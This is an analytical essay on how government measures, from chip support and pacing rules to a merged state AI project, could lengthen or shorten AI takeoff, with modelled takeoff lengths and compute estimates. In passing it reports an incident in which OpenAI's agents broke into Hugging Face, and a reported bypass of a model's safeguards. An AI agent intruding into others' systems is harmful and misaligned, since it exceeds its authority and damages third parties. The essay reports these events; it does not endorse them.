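# How Government Intervention Could Change the Speed of AI Takeoff

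## Takeoff speed and the ways a government can act on it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research help build better systems, which then do more of the research on their own successors. Computer scientists have long discussed this loop, and it has become a practical matter because developers now hand much of their work to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" for the extreme outcome, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months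 or less.

Governments can change the speed of takeoff as well as react to it. A state might take over developers, pool their chips, limit how they use those chips, or merely threaten to do so. Researchers disagree about whether such intervention would speed takeoff or slow it. Some expect a state project to speed it by pooling resources, while others expect official control to slow it through friction. Others think governments would slow it on purpose, or fear that developers would rush to finish before the state steps in.

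### Length and starting date

Takeoff length is the number of months takeoff lasts, regardless of when it begins. Measuring it requires a start point and an end point. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts both the date and the speed of takeoff, provides two usable ones. The start point is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. The end point is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

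Some forecasts extend to a later milestone, superintelligence, so their figures are not comparable. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a 30% chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he does not trust the model very much on dates and trusts it even less on takeoff speed.

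The distinction matters for policy because a government measure can change when takeoff happens, how long it lasts, or both. For example, it can delay takeoff but make it faster when it comes. Expressing takeoff speed mathematically helps show how.

### What sets the pace

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economist's model of competing developers, puts the pace of progress during takeoff into one line:

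pace = research productivity at the current capability × (research share × compute) raised to the research elasticity

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $F$ is an index of capability that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and $\dot F$ is how much of that distance a developer covers per month. $K$ is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity the developer uses to run its models. The research share $x$ is the fraction of compute that goes into making models more capable; the rest serves customers or goes to safety research. The research elasticity $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly $\dot F$ responds to research compute.

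The feedback loop works through research productivity, $\phi$, which rises as the models get better at research. Gan assumes it rises tenfold between the two marks, so by the second mark the same chips yield ten times as much progress. In the AI Futures Project's account, the later acceleration comes mostly from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less once a project runs short of compute for its experiments.

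Whether progress will accelerate at all is still uncertain. Chan and colleagues model this with a quantity they call the returns to research effort, $r$. Progress slows if $r$ is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1, because the growing AI workforce then more than makes up for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. They report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. These estimates rest on limited data, though. Progress could also be slower because training data may run short, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a long training run takes months however capable the researchers are.

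How much a government can change the pace of AI progress by controlling chips depends on the elasticity. Gan sets it at 0.5, which means that four times the compute doubles the pace. At an elasticity of 1, four times the compute would quadruple the pace, and at an elasticity near zero, even a government that controlled every chip in the country would have little influence over it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do.

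### The 18-month scenario

Gan's baseline has compute doubling every six months, with half of it going to research, and he sets the remaining constants so that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. The 18-month figure comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. In a worked example there, imagined risk assessors conclude that going from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI would take 1.5 years at full speed. The group gives the number "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan notes that its published forecasts for this stretch have medians between 9 and 18 months and 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years, so his scenario matches the longest median but is less than half as long as the shortest 90th percentile.

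In Gan's calibration, a developer takes about 15 of the 18 months to cover the first half of the capability index and about 3 to cover the second.

In this equation takeoff ends once a fixed quantity of research has accumulated, and that makes the length easy to work out. For a developer with $m$ times the research compute of the baseline, and with compute still doubling every six months, Gan's solution reduces to

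$$T = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1.83}{\sqrt{m}}\right)\ \text{months}$$

With $m = 1$, this gives 18 months. Halving the research share raises it to 22.1 months, far less than double, because the slowed developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

If a government halts capability research for a year just before the Automated Coder arrives but lets developers keep installing chips, takeoff starts twelve months late with four times the compute. The formula then gives a length of about 11 months instead of 18, so takeoff ends about five months later than it would have. If the order also froze chip installation, takeoff would start a year late and still last 18 months. An unforeseen limit on research that takes effect the day the Automated Coder arrives changes only the length of takeoff. These figures come from a stylised equation, but their direction agrees with the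 AI Futures Project's view that earlier intervention delays the Automated Coder more and lengthens takeoff less.

### From support to a state project

The mildest way for a government to intervene is to help developers. Leading developers want government support with chips, power and permits, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out, and a state that frees land for data centres or speeds up a grid connection raises $K$ or its growth rate. The growth rate matters a lot, since the 18-month takeoff would take about 32 months if compute stayed at its starting level. A government that can speed up the supply of chips can also restrict it, which would slow takeoff. Extra compute speeds takeoff only if developers use it for research, because the pace depends on the product of $x$ and $K$. A subsidised data centre that only serves chatbot users does little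 to raise $\dot F$.

Soft nationalization goes further. It means that the state gradually gains control of private developers through many partial measures, without owning them. The Cairo Review describes it as a staged escalation. The first stage is visibility, through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters, which take up staff time but leave $x$ and $K$ unchanged. The second is conditional permission, which gives officials a say over training runs and releases. A hold on a training run stops progress directly, while a hold on release mainly costs the developer revenue, since its own researchers can still use the model. The third is operational integration, which includes classified development, priority access to hardware and power, and government direction of computing capacity. The state can then raise or lower both $K$ and $x$, depending on whether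 it wants the capacity for research or for running existing models in defence and intelligence work.

The United States has already taken some of these steps. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing but created a voluntary process for developers to give the government 30 days' access to a model before release. Around the same time, the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway", which seems a fair description of who influences releases. Neither measure affected the compute that developers use for research.

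Binding rules can change takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches given capability levels, and its proposals act on different terms of the equation. A temporary pause would require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which takes $x$ to zero, though staff could still find some efficiency gains by hand. A milder version sets minimum shares, for instance 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another proposal acts on $\phi$ by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research, which keeps research productivity at the level of an older, weaker model. This rule would have the most effect in a fast takeoff, when a nine-month-old model is far behind the newest ones.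 The group's preferred regime caps the risk a company may run, as estimated by outside assessors, and lets the company decide what to cut.

Each of these would be a common rule, a limit that binds every developer. A pledge by one company does not have the same effect, since its rivals could keep their research share where it was.

A government project, meaning one state-led effort that absorbs or directs a country's frontier AI development, affects every term in the equation. It pools compute that competing companies now hold separately, and the elasticity determines how much this speeds up progress. Officials choose $x$ directly. The effect on $\phi$ is the hardest to predict. The equation has no separate term for human researchers, so effects on them appear in productivity. Researchers could share what they once kept secret from one another, but security clearances and resignations would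 slow the work. The Cairo Review treats outright takeover as a crisis option because compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional questions would be difficult to resolve quickly.

### Expectation

A government can also change the pace of takeoff before it acts, because developers may change their behaviour when they expect intervention. This anticipation effect works through the same terms as a real measure. A company that expects a cap on its research share next year has a reason to raise the share this year. It can also do work early that a rule would later forbid. The AI Futures Project warns that companies under a pause might generate training data in advance for later use. Expectation could also slow takeoff, if investors who feared a government takeover put less money into data centres and $K$ grew more slowly. Because these effects come before any rule exists,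 they can shift the starting date of takeoff as well as its length.

Some evidence suggests that government expectations already influence AI companies. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to new models and constant consultation about launches, even though the executive order describes the arrangement as voluntary. These reports concern releases, and evidence that such expectations have changed the pace of developers' research is harder to find.

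### The United States at the end of 2026

No federal rule limits how fast American developers may go. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI in general), which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also sets no penalties and does not mention speed. Gan's model therefore predicts no slowing, because each company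 keeps its research share and gains as much as before from raising it. The accord does state that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Trump shows little sign of wanting that soon. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes him telling reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." He opposes both pacing and binding regulation, even though developers themselves have asked for rules. He has been more open to government ownership. In early June he showed interest in public equity stakes in the leading developers, and his administration has already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. A stake would not change any term of the equation unless the government used it to direct the company, though it might well change what developers expect to come next.

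Congress will be less friendly to Trump after the November elections. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin does not think that majority exists yet for rules strong enough to slow the race. He expects Congress to work around the veto through hearings, through provisions in bills that are hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and through narrower measures that both parties like, such as a duty to protect models from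 theft. He guesses that anything stronger will have to wait for another incident at least as shocking as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

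## The view that a government project would speed takeoff by pooling resources

The best-known argument for expecting a government AI project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page set of forecasts that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He was mainly describing what he expected to happen, although he also thought such a project was the only sane option.

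He argues that if AI much smarter than people could decide a war, no government will leave a startup in charge of it. He expects Washington to do little until a few shocking jumps in capability make the problem obvious, and then to act all at once, as it did in March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars to deal with Covid. He imagines the leading developers and cloud companies more or less voluntarily merging their work into a joint venture with the state, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and does not think the government has to seize the laboratories. Congress would put trillions into chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

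Most of his case for the project concerns security and who should command such a technology, but he also argues that pooling resources would speed up AI development. The government would bring the best scientists together, "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that run AI) and build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time. Allies would contribute too, since Britain is home to Google DeepMind and Japan and South Korea have parts of the chip industry.

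Aschenbrenner wanted the project to have a lead partly so that it could give up some of that lead for safety. Companies in a close race have little room to delay a training run by three months because of a worrying safety result. A merged project well ahead of China would have more room to do so.

### Which forecasts have come true

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a post on Dubach's personal blog, checked the essay against events up to May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts it examined had done well, including Aschenbrenner's predictions that electricity would hold back American AI more than chips and that natural gas would fill the gap.

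The political forecasts had done badly. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The administration had loosened controls on chip exports, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten. The closest thing to his project was the Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025 that used language from the Manhattan Project. It directed the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI-assisted science but did not merge any private developers. Dubach gives Aschenbrenner partial credit because defence contracting had grown, citing examples such as Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Defense Department. He calls his verdict provisional because some of the forecasts' deadlines run to 2028 or later.

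Aschenbrenner also expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems on its own, to push the government into action. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came fairly close to this. Since then the government has increased its oversight of the companies but left them separate. Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its job is to coordinate federal agencies and send Trump a report within 120 days. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to a deadline of 31 December for the internal teams and outside auditors they had promised.

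Others doubt that a full merger is coming soon. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks that most democracies are unlikely to seize AI developers and that state control will grow through equity stakes, procurement and the allocation of compute. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that it might be better if artificial general intelligence were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory" (quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

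Even if Aschenbrenner is wrong that the project will happen, he may be right that it would be fast. He did not estimate the speed-up from pooling resources, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project-like programme for AI its top recommendation to Congress, about two years before Aschenbrenner expected Washington to take up the question. In July 2025, Epoch published *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025), which estimates how large a training run such a project could carry out if money and political support were plentiful. Berg and Ho define the project as one that the US government starts, that consolidates the private sector's AI resources, and whose spending reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project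 or the Apollo programme at their peaks.

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's budget at the height of Apollo was about 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion today. Berg and Ho assume that a government AI project would spend the Apollo figure every year for three years.

The next step turns the money into computation, which they measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs:

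$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three yearly purchases, with each year's chips offering 30% more computation per dollar than the last. The next two terms are the annual budget in dollars and the operations per second that a dollar buys, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. The 0.4 is the fraction of their rated speed that chips achieve in a large cluster, and the final 2 reflects the doubling in speed when chips use less precise numbers.

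Berg and Ho also check this result by extending the trend in Nvidia's revenue to estimate what American companies would spend on AI hardware without a national project. The average is about $230 billion a year, which would buy the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the largest training run known in mid-2025 and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4. An earlier Epoch report considered whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year and reach roughly this size by the end of the decade. A national project would get there about two years earlier than that.

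The two routes give similar results because the industry was already on course to spend about as much as an Apollo-sized project would. So even in 2025, most of the gain came from putting the chips under one organisation's control.

Power is the other physical limit. The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and plants of over 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think the project could avoid that delay by claiming new gas-fired plants, since energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas capacity in 2027. It could also expand a site already under development, such as the one in Abilene, Texas, by drawing on nearby power stations. They conclude that chips would run short before power did. That looks less certain now, because Dubach reports that gas turbine manufacturers have sold their output through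 2027 and that waits for the largest models have reached six years, so a project would probably have to take turbines from other buyers.

### What merging alone would add

Berg and Ho separately estimate the project's gain from consolidation alone. If one organisation held all the AI compute now spread across American companies, it would have 4 to 5 times as much as the largest single project. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so this gain equals about one year of progress in scale. The gain is one-off, because after the merger the project's compute can grow only as fast as the country's whole supply.

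Merging accounts for only about one of the two years. Two years of fourfold growth is a factor of 16, which leaves a factor of 3 or 4 to explain after merging. The one-year figure assumes that the project cannot speed up power supply and that its largest run uses the same share of its chips as companies' largest runs do now. The two-year figure assumes that the project can speed up power supply and that it uses every chip in the country for one run lasting 100 days.

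That makes the two-year figure a poor guide to takeoff. During those 100 days the project would have no chips left for the experiments that a growing workforce of AI researchers would need to run. A government that wanted to automate research quickly would probably divide its chips between training and experiments, much as companies do. The factor of 4 to 5 would still apply.

A merger before the Automated Coder would mainly bring the starting date of takeoff forward, while a later one could only shorten what remains.

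### The estimate against 2026 spending

Private spending has grown far beyond the state budget that Berg and Ho assumed. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 at $720–740 billion. That is three times the Apollo-sized annual budget, and about as much as the imagined project would spend over its three years. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, would by itself outspend Apollo at its peak if it carries out its plan to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027, which Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports, citing the Financial Times.

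The comparison is rough, because the companies' totals include data centres outside the United States and spending that has little to do with AI. For instance, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the nearly $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Even if only half of the four companies' spending went to AI in the United States, that half would be one and a half times the assumed state budget.

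An extra $244 billion a year would raise the four companies' combined spending by about a third, while a merger would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 or 5. What remains of Epoch's case therefore depends mostly on a merger. New public money would matter as much as a merger only if Congress appropriated the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected.

State money could become more important if private money ran out. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) fell by 70% in a year, and every company except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. If investors lost patience, compute would grow more slowly, and a government could step in with funding. But money would not prevent every delay. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late.

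The factor of 4 to 5 is uncertain. It dates from mid-2025, and it would be smaller if the largest developer now held a bigger share of the country's chips. A developer with a third of the total could gain at most a factor of three. To reach the full factor, a government project would also have to take over capacity that cloud companies rent to other businesses, which goes well beyond merging a few laboratories.

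### Epoch's own caveats

Berg and Ho warn that the conditions most likely to produce a national project could also make it harder to carry out. A war over Taiwan might persuade Washington to start one while cutting off Nvidia's supply of new chips. They also expect that a large increase in demand could push up chip prices. Both problems affect buying new chips much more than merging those that companies already own. The case for a speedup now rests mostly on merging, so these problems weaken it less than they did in 2025. A war would still slow the growth of compute after the merger.

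Their third caveat applies to merged chips as well. Before attempting a run a thousand times larger than their last one, developers carry out smaller runs to find out what breaks at each new scale, and these take time whatever the budget. Berg and Ho suggest this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A project that suddenly held 4 or 5 times as many chips could run more experiments at once, but it would still have to work its way up to the largest training runs.

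### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Supporters of a project most often have in mind the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to make companies put defence contracts ahead of commercial orders (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). A project with that power would go to the front of the queue for chips, turbines and transformers. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the Act over 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project used a similar priority rating to get what it needed.

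Priority orders change who gets scarce equipment first but do little to increase the supply. Getting equipment first could be a large advantage for a project that competed with private AI companies. A project that had already absorbed those companies would gain less, because it could only move ahead of foreign customers and other industries.

A different part of the Act lets the government pay for new supply, and the Trump administration is already using it. *Trump DPA Orders Shift Energy Dominance Agenda Into High Gear* (Blackmon) describes five presidential determinations of 20 April 2026 under section 303, which allow the Energy Secretary to make purchases and offer finance for energy infrastructure. An earlier White House executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), aims to speed up permits. These measures help private companies build sooner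 without any merger, so a government project's contribution is only what it would add to them.

Officials have also reportedly considered using the Act to threaten AI companies. Early in 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use it on Anthropic, according to a Fortune report that SoylentNews reposted. In November the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using it to press Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang. An unnamed official told the newspaper that the law could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects. The Pentagon told Cook that the discussions "never happened". In both reported cases officials wanted leverage over a company, and neither involved a plan to build AI faster.

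### Gains beyond the number of chips

A merged project could also devote more of its chips to research. Private developers need customers, and in Gan's baseline half of their compute goes to research. A government that raised the research share to 90% would have 1.8 times as much research compute from the same chips. Combined with a merger, that would give the project 7 to 9 times the research compute of today's largest developer. Berg and Ho do not count the gain from a higher research share. The state would have to replace the money from customers, and from the investors they attract, that pays for the next generation of chips. Officials might also want some of the capacity for military uses, which would lower the research share.

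Merging would also end duplicated experiments. Rival companies keep their results secret, so several of them may use compute on the same failed idea. Adding this gain to the factor of 4 to 5 would count it twice, because the factor already treats all the pooled chips as one programme's research compute, which assumes that the teams don't repeat one another's work. A separate gain is that every team would have access to each company's private methods from the first day. This would raise research productivity once, by an amount that depends on how much the companies still have to learn from one another.

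The same is true of bringing the best researchers into one team. If the AI Futures Project is right that progress during takeoff depends mostly on choosing the right experiments, a government project could put the people with the best judgement in charge of all the country's research compute. The benefit would be largest early in takeoff, while people still direct the research, and would shrink as AI systems became better at it. It would also depend on the best researchers agreeing to join.

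Secrecy is the benefit Aschenbrenner values most, though it does the least to speed up the project itself. He argues that private companies cannot withstand determined Chinese espionage, so any lead they build would disappear as soon as China copied their methods and models. The project would lose some speed by vetting and monitoring its researchers and keeping them in secure facilities, but it would keep its lead and so could slow down when safety required it. Some of this protection does not require a merger. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memo of June 2026 tells agencies to guard advanced models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries, while seeking closer partnerships with the companies.

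## The view that government control would slow takeoff through friction

A merged project gains from its extra chips only if its researchers use them as well as the companies did. Many opponents of state control doubt that they would, and expect a government to slow takeoff even while trying to speed it up. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that markets are a way to find out which ideas work, because firms try many things, most of which fail. Under state control, officials would decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop, and they would add reviews, licences and compliance rules. Thierer notes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago.

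The economist Tyler Cowen also wants companies to keep building AI, but for a different main reason. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he recommends "tech accelerationism mixed with capitalism" and a prudent approach to military procurement. The biggest risk he sees is that a government with the most powerful AI would behave badly because nobody could stop it. That would be a reason to limit state control even if a government project were faster.

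Most kinds of friction would show up in Gan's equation as lower research productivity, $\phi$, since the same chips would yield less progress. If a project keeps only a fraction $p$ of the baseline productivity throughout takeoff, and has the same compute, Gan's formula becomes

$$T = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1.83}{p}\right)\ \text{months}$$

Permanently losing half of productivity would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to about 27, and losing a fifth would lengthen it to 20.6. Stopping all research for the first six months of takeoff while chips kept arriving would delay its end by only about 2.4 months, roughly the same delay as the one-fifth productivity loss.

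### Slower decisions

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, complains that Washington "moves at the pace of an entrenched committee" while private investors change their plans overnight. The speed of research depends on thousands of small choices, such as which experiment to run next, when to abandon a failing training run and whom to promote. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who worked for a few years on the technical side of a leading developer, argues that formal procedures would suit this work badly because developers have no reliable recipe for a better model. They often pick the settings for a training run on a hunch and under time pressure, and an experiment may work brilliantly for reasons nobody understands. A project that had to justify each of these guesses to a committee would try fewer of them, which would lower $\phi$ for as long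 as the procedures lasted.

Officials would also find it hard to tell whether the work was going well. They can see benchmark scores, audit trails and whether a company agrees to their terms, but they can't easily see how quickly a team turns an idea into a better model, which jhallard thinks matters more. The people running a project might then learn to please their overseers at the expense of research.

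Slow purchasing would instead affect compute, $K$, which would grow more slowly if the project bought chips and power under ordinary federal rules. The shortfall would widen every month. Politics could also influence the project's spending. Thierer points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and a project might likewise have to keep a badly placed data centre open. Congress could exempt an urgent project from normal purchasing rules, and priority orders would help it get equipment, but neither would speed up its managers' decisions about research.

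### Merging teams and code

Combining several rival developers would slow progress at first. Each has its own code, training methods and model designs, and the merged project would have to choose among them or maintain several at once. jhallard notes that any developer can use new chips, but an improvement designed for one company's models may not work in another's. Much of the most valuable knowledge exists only in researchers' heads and habits, so a government can't seize it.

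Most of this loss would be temporary, because $\phi$ would recover once engineers had rewritten code and learned unfamiliar systems. Some of it would last if the project dropped methods that would have worked better later. jhallard cites Meta as evidence that good researchers do not automatically make a good team. Meta hired leading people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but as of early 2026 it had not regained a place among the top American developers. However, Meta assembled its team from individuals, whereas a government could keep existing teams intact.

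A government can avoid most of the friction of a merger by leaving the companies separate, but it then gives up most of the gain from pooling. It might do better to pick one company that already works well and give it its rivals' chips. Taking over an operating data centre could take weeks, according to jhallard, as long as the recipient can run it, whereas new chip orders take months or years. This would raise one team's $K$ without making it absorb thousands of new colleagues, but most of the other companies' know-how would be wasted.

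Partial control also creates friction. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* warns that government stakes in AI companies would weaken competition and slow innovation by distorting the companies' incentives. Sudden orders can also be disruptive. Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* recounts that Anthropic responded to the June 2026 restrictions by suspending both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. A suspension like this mainly affects customers, though.

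### Clearances and compartments

A secret project would have to vet its staff, and many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreign. According to jhallard, who gives no figure, a meaningful share of leading developers' staff hold work visas or dual citizenship. The project would lose a researcher's work for some months if clearance were slow and permanently if it were refused, and either would lower $\phi$. The government could exempt people it badly needed, but each exemption would weaken the protection that vetting is meant to provide.

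Secret programmes usually divide work into compartments, so even vetted staff learn only what their own task requires. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that researchers under strict security would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams. These restrictions would slow research for as long as they lasted, and would bring back some of the duplicated work that a merger was meant to end. Officials could limit the damage by making the compartments wider, but then any one spy could learn more.

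### How much strict security would cost

The most detailed description of such security is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft standard that sets out what a developer would need to resist the most capable state intelligence services. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest level in a scheme devised by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The standard requires a network with no outside connections, where sealed enclaves hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the part a thief would most want to copy. Only code that staff have tested and signed may run in an enclave. Incoming data must wait in isolation for automated checks and human review, and critical operations on the models need two authorised people.

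The Apollo researcher's post describes how such rules would affect daily work. Researchers would wait for permission to run experiments or use new tools, and sometimes for someone to unlock a workspace that a security system had closed by mistake. They could not run experiments that export a lot of data, because the data might reveal the weights. Work on understanding and controlling models might suffer more than work on making them more capable, since much of it involves probing the newest model directly. The researcher still thinks this is a small burden for protecting such dangerous technology.

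Security on this scale would also limit $K$. Each enclave must sit in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues say that training one model across several distant sites may be infeasible under this rule, and they list it as an open question. A government that had pooled chips spread across the country might therefore be unable to use them for one giant run, though it could still use them for separate experiments. Some chips might not qualify because, according to the draft standard, current commercial hardware has gaps in its security features and new features take years to develop.

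There seems to be no well-founded estimate of how much all this would slow research. The Apollo researcher thinks people in AI strongly underestimate the effect but gives no number. A good estimate would come from comparing similar teams doing the same research inside and outside such a network, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Any figure for $p$ is therefore a guess, including the losses of one fifth and one half above.

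Part of the slowdown would happen only once, and preparation can reduce it. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for chief information security officers, suggests that a developer list the websites its staff rely on and find substitutes, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia, before cutting the connection. Engineers could also test a secure way of reaching the weights while they continue to use the old one. Thiergart's task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which requires them to start on buildings and hardware years ahead. An unprepared project would face a long delay or weaker security. Even a prepared project would still have to wait for approvals.

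The same friction might slow private companies too. The draft standard is for AI companies, and one of its main intended users is a developer close to fully automating its research. If companies adopted the standard on their own, government control would slow AI development further only through any extra rules it added.

### Departures

Most leading researchers could easily leave a government project. In California, where many of them work, employers can't enforce noncompete agreements, and jhallard says that a surprising number of core researchers already have $10 million or more. A new board with the power to replace the chief executive still couldn't make researchers work 80 hours a week.

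jhallard imagines a government that forces Anthropic to train a version of its model without refusals it dislikes. At first people just stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four key people leave within a month, probably beginning with senior safety researchers, and managers spend their time reorganising teams. Investors worry about political interference and the company struggles to pay for the chips it has ordered, which slows the growth of $K$ as well. The government rescues it and demands classified work in return. By the end Claude's development moves "at the speed of Lockheed Martin", the company whose relationship with the Pentagon Aschenbrenner offered as a model, and the government controls a developer that has fallen behind.

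The scenario is a thought experiment in which each step depends on the one before. The dispute that inspired it ended in February 2026, when the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. That dispute was far milder than compelled training, and it did not stop Anthropic from producing new models. The company had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to offer by June.

Departures would lower $\phi$ until others took over the work, and some of the loss would be permanent because the people who left would take knowledge with them. How many left would depend on the terms. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed paying staff on civil-service scales and letting those who objected go elsewhere. Those terms would probably drive out many people who joined for money, but others might stay. jhallard says many top researchers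 care more about mission, prestige and interesting problems than about another million dollars, and a project with most of the country's chips would have plenty of interesting problems.

### Fewer independent bets and no rival

With several developers, a bad decision at one company leaves the others free to try something else. OpenAI's early bet on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, still gives it an advantage in mathematics and science, according to jhallard. A single project that had bet against the idea might have taken much longer to find out that it worked. Competition also selects for good management, because the leading company is likely to be one of the better-run ones. Officials would appoint a single project's managers, and there would be no domestic rival to show that they were doing badly. These effects would lower $\phi$ for as long as there was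 only one project.

The project could fund several internal teams with different approaches, but each would have fewer chips, and the same leadership would decide which to close. Officials would also be tempted to cut overlapping work, since avoiding duplication is one of the arguments for merging.

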